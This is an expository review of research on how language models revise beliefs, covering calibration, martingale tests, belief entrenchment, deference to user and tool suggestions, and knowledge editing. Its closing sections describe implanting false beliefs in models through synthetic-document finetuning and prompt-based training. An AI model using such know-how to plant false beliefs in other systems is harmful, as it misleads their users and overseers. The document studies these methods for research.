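Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, tested current models on accumulating evidence. Each item has a biological hypothesis, such as that a certain drug increases the activity of a certain gene in a cancer cell line. The model gives a probability before seeing any evidence and again after each of up to sixteen results from related experiments. It never sees the result that decides whether the hypothesis is true. Half of the hypotheses are true.

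The researchers measure each update in decibans, a unit that Alan Turing used in wartime codebreaking:

update in decibans = 10 × log₁₀ (new odds ÷ old odds)

An update of 10 decibans multiplies the odds by 10, and one of 3 decibans roughly doubles them. Decibans add up, so two updates of 3 decibans make one of 6. In the naphthalene example, going from 0.6 to 0.8 is an update of 4.3 decibans. Percentage points understate updates near 0 and 100%. Moving from 50% to 51% takes less than 0.2 decibans, while moving from 98% to 99% takes about 3.

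The table shows how far three models moved towards the truth, on average, after all sixteen results. The last column gives each model's Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, on a larger set of items. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% would score 0.25.

| Model | Movement towards the truth | Odds multiplied by | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
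| Qwen3, without reasoning | +4.37 decibans | 2.7 | 0.334 |
| Ibis0 classifier | +3.65 decibans | 2.3 | 0.177 |
| Claude Opus 5 | +1.39 decibans | 1.4 | 0.277 |

Ibis0 is the researchers' name for versions of Qwen3 they trained on this task. Of all the models they tested, Claude Opus 5 moved least and Qwen3 without reasoning moved most. Starting from 50%, an update of 1.39 decibans would take a model to 58%, and one of 4.37 decibans to 73%.

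Igoe and colleagues also checked the size of individual updates against actual outcomes. By this measure, Claude Opus 5's updates were too large, although the previous comparison suggests that it underreacted. When a model raises its odds by 5 decibans, the odds that the hypothesis is true should be 5 decibans higher than when the model starts from the same probability and hardly moves. They summarise this comparison as a slope, which is 1 if the updates are the right size and less than 1 if they are too large. Every model had a slope below 1. Qwen3 without reasoning had a slope of 0.13, so its updates were about eight times too large. The best slope was 0.89, and Claude Opus 5's was between the two.

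A model can overreact and still make little progress because the total includes only net movement. If it moves 5 decibans towards the truth after one result and 4 away after the next, its total is 1 deciban.

The overreaction is probably smaller than the slopes suggest. Igoe and colleagues recorded one answer from each model at each step, so some of the movement is random variation, which lowers the slope. Random variation can't explain all of the overreaction, because the Ibis0 classifier's answers have no randomness and its slope was still only 0.41. Training can correct most of the problem. The slope of 0.89 came from a version of Qwen3 that the researchers had trained by rewarding accurate probabilities, and which also answers without reasoning first.

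Two of their other tests require only the model's own probabilities. In the first, they reordered the results, which shouldn't affect the final probability. Early results had more influence than late ones on some models, by about 1 deciban for the Ibis0 classifier. In the second, they compared the combined effect of a supporting and an opposing result with the sum of their separate effects. The two differed by 7.5 decibans for Qwen3 without reasoning and by less than 1 for the versions trained with rewards. This test is less conclusive, because Bayes' theorem requires the effects to add up only if the two results are independent once we know whether the hypothesis is true. Two experiments on the same cells might share an error, for example.

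Taking in evidence over many turns and using it are also separate skills. A model might correctly work out from a series of readings that a thermometer reads six degrees low, but fail to subtract six degrees when predicting the next reading. Larger models are better at the first step, but this doesn't reliably improve their predictions.

### Why studies disagree about overreaction

Other studies also differ on whether models make too little or too much of new evidence. Ilanyan and Jain, in *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, asked Llama-3.1-70B to estimate an opponent's hand in poker. Its 1,084 answers were slightly closer to the probabilities based on the cards alone than to those that also accounted for the opponent's actions, so the model gave those actions too little weight. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*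 (2026) reports that reasoning models inferred more from new data than a rational agent would.

| Study | What it compared the updates with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Imran and colleagues | The model's own likelihoods | Too small |
| Yuan and colleagues | Changes in a crowd's forecasts | Too small |
| Ilanyan and Jain | Probabilities calculated from the cards and the opponent's actions | Too small |
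| Igoe and colleagues | How often the hypotheses were true | Too large |
| *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* | The movement expected of a rational agent | Too large |

These results don't necessarily conflict, because an update can be too small given the model's own likelihoods and still too large given how often such hypotheses turn out to be true. Suppose a model raises its probability for a hypothesis from 50% to 70% after seeing some evidence. If it gave that evidence a probability of 0.8 if the hypothesis is true and 0.2 if it is false, it should have moved to 80%, so it underreacted. But if such hypotheses turn out to be true only 60% of the time after evidence of this kind, it also overreacted, and its likelihoods were too extreme.

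The result also depends on the strength of the evidence. A model that moved its odds by 3 decibans whatever it read would underreact to a decisive experiment and overreact to a rumour. Researchers who tested it with strong evidence would therefore reach the opposite conclusion from those who used weak evidence.

The wording and format of a question can also make a model appear to overreact or underreact. A scale from 1 to 10 hides small changes, which makes a model look unresponsive. Single answers sampled at random add changes unrelated to the evidence. A claim that language models in general overreact or underreact is therefore of little use unless it specifies the task, the form of the answer and the standard of comparison.

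### Coherent but ad hoc

A model can pass the test even when its explanation is ad hoc. Suppose it blames the 74 °C reading on "interference". When asked, it gives a prior of 0.6 for interference, likelihoods of 0.8 with interference and 0.3 without it, and a posterior of 0.8. These four numbers are the same as in the first example, so they are equally coherent. But there is no known reason why interference would produce a reading of 74 °C, whereas chemists know why impure samples melt gradually.

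A researcher can make it harder for a model to accommodate any result by asking in advance how probable it considers several possible readings. If the model gives 74 °C a probability of 0.8 under interference, only 0.2 is left for all other readings, so it can't use interference to explain 86 °C equally well.

This check doesn't test whether the model's prior is reasonable. A model that starts out almost certain of interference can remain so and still be coherent, just as how we divide blame between a theory and its auxiliary assumptions depends on our priors.

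A model may also produce numbers to fit a pattern. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) found that large models came close to Bayesian updating by default, but could accurately follow a different rule, such as one for motivated reasoning, when the prompt described it. Their stated probabilities can therefore reflect what the prompt seems to require. A model trained on many textbook examples of Bayes' theorem might give likelihoods that suit the posterior it is about to state.

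Extreme probabilities can make the test too easy. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) repeated experiments that psychologists had done with people and found that the models' posteriors matched their own priors and likelihoods well. But in one of the experiments, 99.0% of GPT-4o's likelihood ratios and 95.6% of Claude's were infinite, because the models assigned the evidence zero probability under one of the hypotheses. An infinite ratio leads to a posterior of 100% from any prior above zero, so a match on such items shows little about how a model weighs evidence.

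Coherence is also separate from honesty. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) points out that a decision maker can truthfully report beliefs that don't obey the laws of probability. Someone can also make up four numbers that obey those laws.

Researchers can avoid invented likelihoods by observing the actual ones. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) applies the BCC to games in which one model has to infer something hidden about another. The evidence is the opponent's actions, and the likelihoods are the probabilities the opponent model gives to those actions. Because the model under test has no influence on these likelihoods, the test measures both whether that model understands its opponent and whether its own probabilities are coherent. The method works only when researchers can rerun the source of the evidence under each hypothesis.

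## Changes of mind that can be predicted in advance

Suppose again that a model puts the probability that the naphthalene sample is impure at 0.6, but that the user hasn't melted it yet. The model thinks an impure sample would melt gradually with a probability of 0.8, and a pure one with a probability of 0.3. These numbers already determine what its credence should be after either result:

| Result | Sample impure | Sample pure | Total | Credence in impurity afterwards |
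|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melts gradually | 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 | 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 | 0.60 | 0.48 ÷ 0.60 = 0.8 |
| Melts sharply | 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 | 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.12 ÷ 0.40 = 0.3 |

If we weight the two later credences by the probability of each result, their average is the credence the model has now:

0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.6

The expected later credence equals the present one because multiplying each later credence by the total for its row undoes the division in the last column. That leaves 0.48 + 0.12, which is the probability that the sample is impure. The same is true of any evidence, so a Bayesian's expected future credence always equals her present one. Statisticians call this the martingale property.

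The property requires only that the average change be zero, so the model can still predict which way its credence will probably move. In the example, its credence has a 0.6 probability of rising by 0.2 and a 0.4 probability of falling by 0.3.

Now suppose the sample melts sharply, and the model replies that some impurities don't make melting gradual and raises its credence to 0.7. If it would have raised its credence to 0.8 after gradual melting, its expected credence was 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.76, and it had no reason to start at 0.6. If both results would raise its credence, the average must be above 0.6 however probable each result is. A model that counts every possible result as support for its view therefore always violates the martingale property. Checking for this violation can help detect accommodation, since each reply may seem sensible on its own.

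*Polarization Is Not Standard Bayesian* applies the same rule to politics. People can often use where they live and whom they know to predict how their opinions will change. A standard Bayesian who could predict such a change would already have made it.

### Evidence that a model makes up

*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) tests whether language models have this property when they learn from examples in a prompt. Its example is a drug company that has results for 50 of the 100 patients in a trial. The company asks a model to invent results for the others, one after another, and repeats this many times. The invented patients contain no new information, so on average they shouldn't change the model's prediction for a real one. If they do, the model has learned something from data it made up, which the paper calls an "introspective hallucination".

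Their experiments used simpler data. In one, a model saw 50 flips of a biased or fair coin and continued the sequence. Most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian over 25 further flips, but GPT-4 did not for two of the three coins. Deviations were more frequent over 100 further flips. When the data were random numbers around a fixed average, every model tested except GPT-3.5 clearly deviated. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also deviated on short texts about whether patients had a symptom and a disease. The researchers concluded that this kind of learning is not Bayesian.

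A long sequence is a harsh test, as they acknowledge. A model with a 1% chance of error at each step has a 63% chance of making at least one error in 100 steps. The models tested also all date from 2023 or earlier.

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, object to treating such failures as refutations. They discuss the related finding that models change their predictions when someone reorders the examples, and propose measuring how much this reduces accuracy. In their tests, the models' predictions were closer to a Bayesian's than to the observed frequencies. The difference was clearest with few examples. For example, after two heads in two tosses, someone who copied the observed frequency would be certain of a third.

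### Answering the same question repeatedly

A model's credences can also drift when it reads its own answers. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B to answer a multiple-choice question many times in one reply. They used the token probabilities of the options as the model's credences. The model gets no new information about the question, so its average credences should stay the same.

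In an example with Llama, the model's probabilities shifted noticeably over about the first five answers and then settled. Kim and colleagues suggest that a few answers give the model little information about its own uncertainty, while a longer list summarizes it. They reduced the drift either by putting a few answers from separate, ordinary runs into the prompt or by training the model so that its early probabilities matched its later ones.

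The researchers describe the settled credences as the model's true belief, but these were often less accurate than its normal answers. On a set of common-sense questions, Llama got 78% right when asked normally and only 50% after a long run of answers. Putting five ordinary answers in the prompt brought this back to 78%. It also made the model's confidence a worse guide to its accuracy, with an average gap of about 20 percentage points instead of 13. Training reduced the gap to 7 points when the researchers also supplied five answers. They note that their method stabilises a model's beliefs whether or not those beliefs are true.

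### The Martingale Score

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, use the property to study chain of thought, in which a model reasons in writing before it answers. For each of many questions, they compare an earlier credence with a later one and fit a straight line:

change in credence = slope × prior + constant

The slope is the Martingale Score. A slope of 0.1 means that a claim that starts at 80% gains, on average, 6 percentage points more than one that starts at 20%. He et al. call a positive slope belief entrenchment, because the model tends to move further towards the view it already held. If the martingale property holds, the prior doesn't predict the average change, so the slope is zero apart from chance variation.

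They used three kinds of question:

- Forecasts of real events, from the websites Metaculus and Polymarket.
- Opinions from r/ChangeMyView, a forum where people invite others to argue against them.
- Decisions on whether a machine-learning conference should accept a paper, given its abstract and reviews.

The six models were GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1, DeepSeek V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick. Each answered with no special instruction, when told to think critically about its own view, and when told to argue only for that view. The slope was positive in 51 of the 54 combinations.

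The published averages are 0.037 for forecasts, 0.103 for opinions and 0.086 for paper decisions. These are slopes for a single step of reasoning, so the effect could add up over a long answer. The average for paper decisions seems to ignore minus signs. Averaging the individual scores with their signs gives 0.057, while the other two averages hardly change. These are the signed averages for each instruction:

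| Questions | No instruction | Think critically | Argue only for your view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Opinions | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Paper decisions | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.00 |

Telling a model to think critically made little difference except in forecasting. Telling it to argue for only one side should have increased entrenchment everywhere, but all three negative slopes occurred under this instruction, in paper decisions. This may be because some models started with credences so extreme that they had little room to move except back. If so, a low score can result from extreme initial confidence as well as from openness to evidence.

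He and colleagues also had each model debate a copy of itself. In forecasting, 12 of the 18 debate scores were negative, and none of the 18 differed significantly from zero. In paper decisions, all 18 were positive, and their average, 0.14, was higher than the average for chain of thought. But one step of a debate may contain more argument than one step of chain of thought, so the two aren't directly comparable.

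In forecasting, settings with scores further from zero had less accurate forecasts. With chain of thought, a score of zero corresponded to forecasts slightly better than always answering 50%, and a score of 0.04 to forecasts slightly worse. The relation remained after He and colleagues accounted for the model, the instruction and the type of reasoning. They did not find it in paper decisions, perhaps because acceptance is an unreliable measure of quality.

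### Whose credence the score measures

GPT-4o, not the models under test, supplied these credences. It read the models' reasoning and was prompted to give its own probability, as an "independent third-party observer", once before the first step and again after each step. The score therefore measures whether the reasoning tends to push GPT-4o further in the direction it already leaned.

This could produce a positive slope even if the model under test never changed its mind. Suppose GPT-4o and Llama, the model under test, both think a certain bill will probably pass. GPT-4o starts at 65%, reads Llama's arguments that it will pass, and goes up to 75%. Llama may have been at 75% all along. GPT-4o also gives all the numbers in one reply, after it has seen the full reasoning, so the conclusion could influence its supposedly initial opinion.

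The researchers compared GPT-4o's evaluations with those of other models and two people, who each evaluated about 20 problems. The correlations ranged from 0.72 to 0.88. But the people had the same instructions as GPT-4o, so their agreement shows that readers found similar arguments persuasive, and provides little evidence about the credence of the model that wrote them.

### Scores of zero and wrong priors

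Even with perfect measurements, a score of zero would not show that a model revises its beliefs well. A model that never changes its mind scores zero, and so does one that moves only a tenth as far as it should. In the naphthalene example, the second model would go to 0.62 after gradual melting and 0.57 after sharp melting, so its average expected belief would still be 0.6 × 0.62 + 0.4 × 0.57 = 0.6. The comparison with the model's own likelihoods would catch this error.

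The slope can also miss the accommodation described earlier. A model that raises its credence by 10 percentage points on every question, whatever the evidence, has a slope of zero because the change doesn't depend on the prior. The increase would appear in the equation's constant, which would be 0.1, so researchers should report both numbers.

A nonzero slope does not prove incoherence either. The martingale property concerns the reasoner's own expectations, while the score uses what actually happened. *Identifying Assumptions and Research Dynamics* (2024) makes this distinction for Bayesians who start with a wrong model of the world. They expect their beliefs to satisfy the property, but those beliefs generally violate it.

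Suppose a model is too cautious in judging whether naphthalene samples are impure. Of the samples it considers 60% likely to be impure, 90% are, and of those it considers 40% likely to be impure, 10% are. It then sees how each sample melts and updates perfectly by Bayes' theorem, using correct likelihoods. Its average credence rises from 0.60 to 0.675 in the first group and falls from 0.40 to 0.328 in the second. This gives a slope of about 0.74, nearly three times the highest score He and colleagues report. The model looks extremely entrenched, but its only mistake was to start with priors too close to 50%.

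If a model is overconfident, by contrast, the evidence tends to pull its high credences down and its low ones up, so its slope is negative even if it updates perfectly. Kim and colleagues say chat models are often overconfident. If the models tested here were, their wrong priors would have made entrenchment harder to find, and something other than those priors would have to explain the positive slopes.

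### Correcting for noise

Random errors in the prior also push the slope down. If a model's credence is really 60% but a judge reads it as 70%, the next reading will probably be lower, and the model will seem to have changed its mind. For a rational reasoner, the measured slope tends towards

−(variance of the errors) ÷ (variance of the true credences + variance of the errors)

If the standard deviation is 20 percentage points for the true credences and 5 for the errors, this is −0.0025 ÷ 0.0425, or about −0.06. That is large enough to hide a typical score in the study by He and colleagues, who don't mention the problem.

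*LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* offers a correction that needs three successive readings of a credence. It replaces the usual slope with

covariance of (third − second) with first ÷ covariance of second with first

The error in the first reading does not affect the other two, so it no longer creates a false relation between the prior and the change. The correction assumes that the errors in successive readings are unrelated, which may not be true if a judge repeatedly misreads the same model in the same way. The researchers tried it on a simulated rational agent with noisily measured credences. The usual slope was −0.035, which would suggest that the agent overreacted, and the corrected slope was 0.002.

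They used a second test from Augenblick and Rabin's *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (2019). A Bayesian who changes her mind a lot should become more certain on average. For a yes-or-no question, movement is the square of the change in credence, and uncertainty is credence × (1 − credence). In the naphthalene example, the expected movement is 0.6 × 0.2² + 0.4 × 0.3² = 0.06. Uncertainty is 0.24 before the experiment and 0.18 on average afterwards, so the expected fall in uncertainty equals the expected movement. A model that keeps swinging between 80% and 30% without becoming more certain moves too much. Noise adds to the movement, so this test needs a correction too.

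### Overreaction to experimental results

In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and three other models chose chemical experiments in batches over ten rounds. For example, they might choose combinations of solvent, temperature and several other conditions for a reaction, learn how well each combination worked, and then choose the next batch. GPT-5-mini read the models' reasoning and estimated how likely they thought each option was to be part of the best combination.

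All five models overreacted on all six datasets used for this analysis. In every round, the corrected slopes were negative and the beliefs moved too much. Beliefs moved about three times as far after the first results as in later rounds. The researchers got the same result when they inferred the models' beliefs from the experiments they chose. The result was also similar whether the prompt used real chemical names, generic labels with some chemical properties, or unrelated words such as car brands and trees.

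The correction removes the effect of noise but not the effect of a wrong prior. The estimated beliefs were clearly overconfident compared with the true performance of the options, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the overconfidence came from the models or from GPT-5-mini. Models that began with overconfident guesses and updated coherently would also have negative slopes and large first movements, so overconfident first guesses may explain some of the apparent overreaction.

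These findings are compatible with those of He and colleagues, who studied reasoning without controlled new evidence. Their model received all its information before it started reasoning, except for its opponent's arguments in debates. In the chemistry experiments, the model received new measurements after every batch. A model could become more convinced of its view as it reasons without new information, and still abandon that view too quickly when new data arrive.

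### Giving a model both results

The most direct test for accommodation would use both possible results of the same experiment. A researcher could ask the model for the probability that the sample is impure, then say in half of the conversations that it melted gradually and in the other half that it melted sharply. If the model's average credence rises in both groups, it has violated the martingale property, regardless of how probable it thought each result was. Random errors would largely cancel out over many conversations, and a wrong prior couldn't explain the rise because the test doesn't depend on how often samples really melt gradually. A model that never changes its mind would still satisfy the property, but the researcher would see that neither result had changed its credence.

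He and colleagues supplied no contrasting results, and the models in the chemistry experiments saw only real measurements. The slopes from these two studies can therefore show a general tendency across many questions, but not whether a model would have explained away the opposite result on a particular question.

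## How firmly and how widely a revised belief is held

Two models can give the same credence and still need very different amounts of evidence to change it. Suppose one person has seen a coin land heads once in two tosses, and another has seen twenty heads in forty. If both started out treating every possible bias of the coin as equally likely (a uniform prior), each should estimate the probability of heads as

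(heads + 1) / (tosses + 2)

The estimated probability of heads is 2/4 for the first person and 21/42 for the second, so both estimate 0.5. One more head should move the first estimate to 3/5, or 0.60, but the second only to 22/43, or 0.51. The weight of a belief is the number of new observations it takes to move it. The second person's belief has twenty times the weight of the first's, but asking for their estimates before the extra toss would not reveal this difference.

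### Measuring weight

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, measured weight in nine open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The models had between 8 and 397 billion parameters. Each prompt described a coin with an unknown but fixed probability of heads, and the researchers set the model's belief about it in one of six ways:

- **Record.** The prompt lists up to 64 outcomes in order.
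- **Summary.** The prompt gives only the numbers of heads and tails.
- **Told rate.** A source reports the probability of heads. The prompt says that the source was right about 95% or 55% of the time in the past.
- **Instruction.** The prompt tells the model to assume a certain probability, in the strictest version regardless of any observations.
- **Steering.** The researchers add a fixed vector to the model's activations, based on the difference between records with many heads and records with few.
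- **Transplant.** They copy the activations from the end of a long record into a short one.

They then showed the model the same new tosses, usually sixteen, of which either 25% or 75% were heads. Across many such prompts, they fitted this equation to the model's answers:

new estimate = c + a × π + S × κ

Here π is the proportion of heads in the old evidence and κ is the proportion in the new tosses. The slope a measures how much of the old belief remains, S measures how strongly the model responds to the new tosses, and c is a constant. If m is the number of new tosses, the weight of the old belief is

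w = m × a / S

If a Bayesian has seen 64 tosses and then sees 16 more, her new estimate is (1 + 64π + 16κ) / 82. So a is 64/82, S is 16/82, and w, which is 16 × a/S, is 64. If she had started out fairly sure that the coin was fair, w would be the same, because a and S would shrink in the same proportion. For the same reason, a model that states all its probabilities too close to 50% gets the same w as one that doesn't.

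### The same evidence in different forms

A record and a summary of the same tosses contain the same information about the coin. For six of the models, Li and colleagues paired records and summaries of 64 tosses that had led to almost the same estimate, then added the same 16 tosses to both. In four models, the summary-based estimate moved 1.6 to 2.2 times as far as the record-based estimate. In Qwen3.8-27B, the record-based estimate moved 2.5 times as far as the summary-based one. In Qwen3-32B, both estimates moved equally far.

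Weight also depended on the question. The researchers asked either for the probability that the next toss would be heads or for the expected number of heads in the next hundred tosses. A Bayesian would derive both answers from the same estimate. The table shows how many observations 64 tosses were worth in five of the larger models:

| Model | Record, next toss | Summary, next toss | Record, next hundred | Summary, next hundred |
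|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 53 | 42 | 24 | 128 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 28 | 107 | 38 | 151 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 23 | 21 | 28 | 37 |
| Qwen3-235B | 28 | 32 | 34 | 100 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 27 | 25 | 20 | 9 |

The nine models gave 64 tosses the weight of 20 to 53 observations when the tosses were presented as a record, and 9 to 151 when they were presented as a summary. The largest models were no closer to 64 than the smallest.

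These weights are averages and can hide very different answers. When Qwen3-235B was given a summary and asked about the next hundred tosses, 74% of its answers repeated the summary's proportion and ignored the new tosses. The rest used the new tosses in various ways. So its weight of 100 doesn't mean that it usually made a small, cautious revision.

How firmly the models held a rate they had been told depended just as much on the question. Llama-3.1-8B didn't revise the rate at all when asked about the next hundred tosses, but gave it the weight of 54 observations when asked about the next toss. A careful reader would trust an unreliable source less from the start and drop its claim once the tosses contradicted it. Only Qwen3-32B did both when asked about the next hundred tosses.

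The errors almost disappeared when three of the models reasoned in writing before answering. Sixty-four tosses then carried the weight of 58 to 67 observations, whether presented as a record or a summary. In Qwen3.8-27B, the weight of the record rose from 28 to 63 and that of the summary fell from 107 to 67. The models wrote down the old counts, added the new ones and calculated a proportion from the totals. In 179 of the 183 cases where Qwen3.8-27B made a miscount that affected the result, its answer matched the miscount.

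Li and colleagues also tested three current proprietary models. GPT-6 Sol gave a record of 64 tosses a weight of 67 to 72, but gave a summary only 39 to 49. Gemini 4 Argon gave both forms 58 to 64, and Claude Opus 5.5 gave both 66. Claude's result is unsurprising because its reasoning can't be switched off. Gemini's reasoning was switched off, though it still used some on 5% of prompts, so its result suggests that a model can get the weights about right without writing out the counts. But nobody outside Google can check what Gemini computes before it replies.

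### Whether a model keeps count of its evidence

Li and colleagues propose that the open models hold an answer without the evidence behind it. On this view, a model doesn't keep a count of the tosses it has seen. It makes a new estimate from the text each time someone asks, and the weight depends on what it picks up from the text that time. This would explain why the form of the evidence matters so much and why written counts help.

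One test of this idea blocked Llama-3.1-8B from looking back at the first 48 tosses of a 64-toss record. The model had already processed the last 16 with the earlier ones in view, so a running count could have survived. But the weight of the record fell from about 14 observations to 4, and its influence on the model's prediction fell to about a third. Because both fell together, the test can't rule out that the model stores the weight separately.

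Adding a steering vector to Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B shifted the prediction about as much as a real record would, or more. But after sixteen new tosses, at most 12% of the shift remained in Llama and 24% in Qwen, compared with 42% and 43% for real records. A passage of the same length about a town library left the shift in place, so the new tosses must have removed it. This fits the proposal, because the model had no text supporting the steered belief to reread.

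In Qwen3.8-27B, however, the steered belief lasted at least as well as one from a real record. When the researchers wrote the vector at sixteen positions, 40% of the shift remained, compared with 29% for a real record. Three-quarters of this model's layers carry a running state forward instead of looking back at earlier text, which might explain why it differs from the other two models. But it is also newer than they are, so the experiment can't show which feature matters.

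Most evidence is harder to count than coin tosses. A model's belief that naphthalene melts at 80 °C comes from textbooks and measurements of varying quality, which don't add up to a total the model could write down. Li and colleagues tested only beliefs that came from the prompt or from changes to activations, so their weights don't measure how firmly models hold what they learned in training.

Weight also matters for only some kinds of evidence. Suppose two models both say that 60% of the jars in a storeroom are impure, one as if it had seen five jars and the other as if it had seen a hundred. If another jar turns out to be pure, the first model should lower its estimate to 50% and the second only to 59%. But if the user takes a new jar and its contents melt gradually, both models should raise their credence that this jar is impure from 60% to 80%, as in the earlier calculation. A model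 can therefore pass the Bayesian test on a single sample even if its weight is badly wrong.

### How much earlier preferences count

A model often has a preference among several answers before a user or a tool suggests one. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, propose a law for how a suggested answer changes that preference. They measured the probability that a model gave to each candidate answer before and after showing it a message that proposed one of them. Their study covers more than ten million trials with twelve open-weight models on eight kinds of problem.

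For any two answers, one of which the message proposes, the law can be written as

new odds = (old odds)^k × boost

The odds are for the proposed answer against the other one. The exponent k determines how much of the earlier preference remains, and the boost is the effect of the message. For a Bayesian, k is 1 and the boost is the likelihood ratio. Kawada and Kellis call k the "prior weight", but unlike the weight measured by Li and colleagues, it isn't a number of observations.

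One of their examples is the sum 4 × 28 + 15. The answer is 127, but a calculator reports 137. Suppose the model favours 127 by 8 to 1 before seeing the report, and the report favours 137 by 5 to 1. A Bayesian would still favour 127, by 8 to 5. If k is 1/3, the model's earlier preference shrinks to 2 to 1, because 2 is the cube root of 8. The model then favours 137 by 5 to 2, giving up a correct answer that a Bayesian would have kept.

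On arithmetic problems, k ranged from 0.20 to 0.65 across the nine models tested. It ranged from 0.30 to 0.85 when a user made the suggestion and from 0.00 to 0.44 when a tool did. Every model had a lower k for tools, meaning it discounted its own earlier preference more after a tool's suggestion than after a user's. Tools' suggestions also boosted wrong answers more than users' did.

Kawada and Kellis estimated k by comparing different suggested answers to the same problem. Their comparison with a Bayesian assumes that the source was equally likely to make any of the mistakes. If a source tends to make the same mistakes as the model, it is more likely to suggest the wrong answers that the model already gives a high probability. Suggesting one of these answers should then raise its probability by less, and even a perfect Bayesian would appear to have a k below 1. But this doesn't easily explain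 why k was lower for tools, since a calculator should share fewer of a model's mistakes than a person does.

Earlier preferences still had a large effect. Gemma-4-31B accepted its own most common wrong answer 65% of the time, but comparable wrong answers only 6% of the time. A tool that makes the same mistakes as the model is therefore more dangerous than one that makes as many mistakes at random.

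The description of the source mattered even when the message came from a user. Models accepted a wrong answer more often after "my calculator showed" than after "I believe the answer is", with a median difference of about 18 percentage points. It is reasonable to trust a calculator more than an opinion about a sum, but the model cannot tell from the text alone whether the user used one.

If k applies again with each message in a longer conversation, the original preference has an exponent of k² after two messages, or 0.25 when k is 0.5. The law also predicts that later messages count for more than earlier ones, whereas a Bayesian would reach the same belief from two independent messages in either order. Kawada and Kellis found that later messages did count for more, though the law did not predict the size of the effect exactly. Models largely discounted exact repetitions of a message, which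 is sensible because a repetition adds no evidence.

The exponent can also vary by subject within the same model. In Llama-3.3-70B, it was 0.64 on arithmetic and 0.17 on logic puzzles. A model that holds firmly to its answers in one subject may therefore not do so in another.

### Judging an answer and using it

A belief can also be firm but isolated, so that a model states it when asked but doesn't apply it elsewhere. Kawada and Kellis tested this with logic puzzles in which a solution has to satisfy a list of constraints. The model judged whether a proposed solution was valid, and in a separate trial it had to solve the puzzle with the same solution offered as a suggestion. Qwen3-32B rejected every invalid solution when it could work through the constraints, but gave every one of them as its own answer when solving the puzzle. Each of the twelve models adopted at least 93% of the solutions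 it had rejected.

This apparently extreme failure to apply a belief may only be a failure to check, since the model hadn't judged the solution in the conversation where it used it. On science problems, ten of the twelve models wrote almost no working before they answered. Gemma-4-31B wrote more, and its rate of adopting wrong answers fell from 45% in the trials with the least working to 21% in those with the most. A fairer test of whether a judgment affects later answers would ask for both in the same conversation.

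### Ripple effects

Researchers have studied the spread of a changed belief mainly by editing a fact in a model's weights. In 2023, Roi Cohen and colleagues introduced a set of tests called RippleEdits, which check what happens to related facts. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) explains some of them with an edit that gives the musician Prince a new sibling:

| Question after the edit | Correct answer |
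|---|---|
| What is the profession of Prince's sibling? | The new sibling's profession |
| Who is the sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | The new sibling, because Prince founded it |
| Who is the sibling of the man with Prince's full name? | The new sibling |
| Who is Prince's mother? | The same person as before |

Cohen and colleagues found that editing a fact in a model failed to update the facts that depend on it. In 2024, Hase and colleagues found the same problem in a model they trained on a partly artificial corpus. An edited model can therefore give the new answer to the question its developers trained it on and still reason from the old one.

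The last row of the table shows that an answer key also has to specify what should stay the same. Siblings share at least one parent, so if the model believes that Prince and his new sibling have no parent in common, it has to revise something about one family or the other. The key keeps Prince's mother the same, but logic alone doesn't require that, so this is again the problem of choosing which statement to give up.

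*Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) lists both the related facts that should change after an edit and those that should stay the same. When an edit changes the US president from Biden to Trump, the First Lady should change too, but the country's capital, currency, language and continent should not. Because the facts that should stay the same are also about the US, testing them is more likely to reveal unwanted changes than testing facts about something unrelated.

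Even with the two lists, the edit doesn't specify whether the model should update its belief or revise it. The model's answer that Biden was president in 2022 should stay the same after an update, but it might also need to change after a revision.

### Facts implanted by training

Developers can also change a model's belief through synthetic document finetuning, which means training the model on many invented documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that treat a false claim as true. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) compared this method with prompting and editing, and found that the resulting beliefs differed in depth.

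They also studied which features of the documents make the training work. They started with poor documents that contradicted the intended story, supported it only vaguely and contained obvious placeholders such as "[Name Here]", then had the language model Claude improve different aspects of them. Consistency and direct statements of the false claim mattered much more than realism, and the apparent credibility of the source made little difference. Replacing technical language with everyday language somewhat weakened the belief, particularly in a test that gave the model highly technical descriptions.

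A careful reader would trust a textbook more than an anonymous rumour. If training largely ignores that difference, a model may come to hold a belief strongly even when the documents don't justify it. In conversation, by contrast, the models in Kawada and Kellis's study responded strongly to how a message described its source. So we can't infer how a model weighed sources in training from how it responds to them in conversation.

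*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes an attempt to get the effect of such training without retraining the model for each new fact. The researchers put a fact in the system prompt (the model's opening instructions) and trained the model to continue with documents that assumed the fact was true. They used about 200 to 500 documents per fact. For comparison, they trained 25 other models on one fact each, with 10,000 documents per model.

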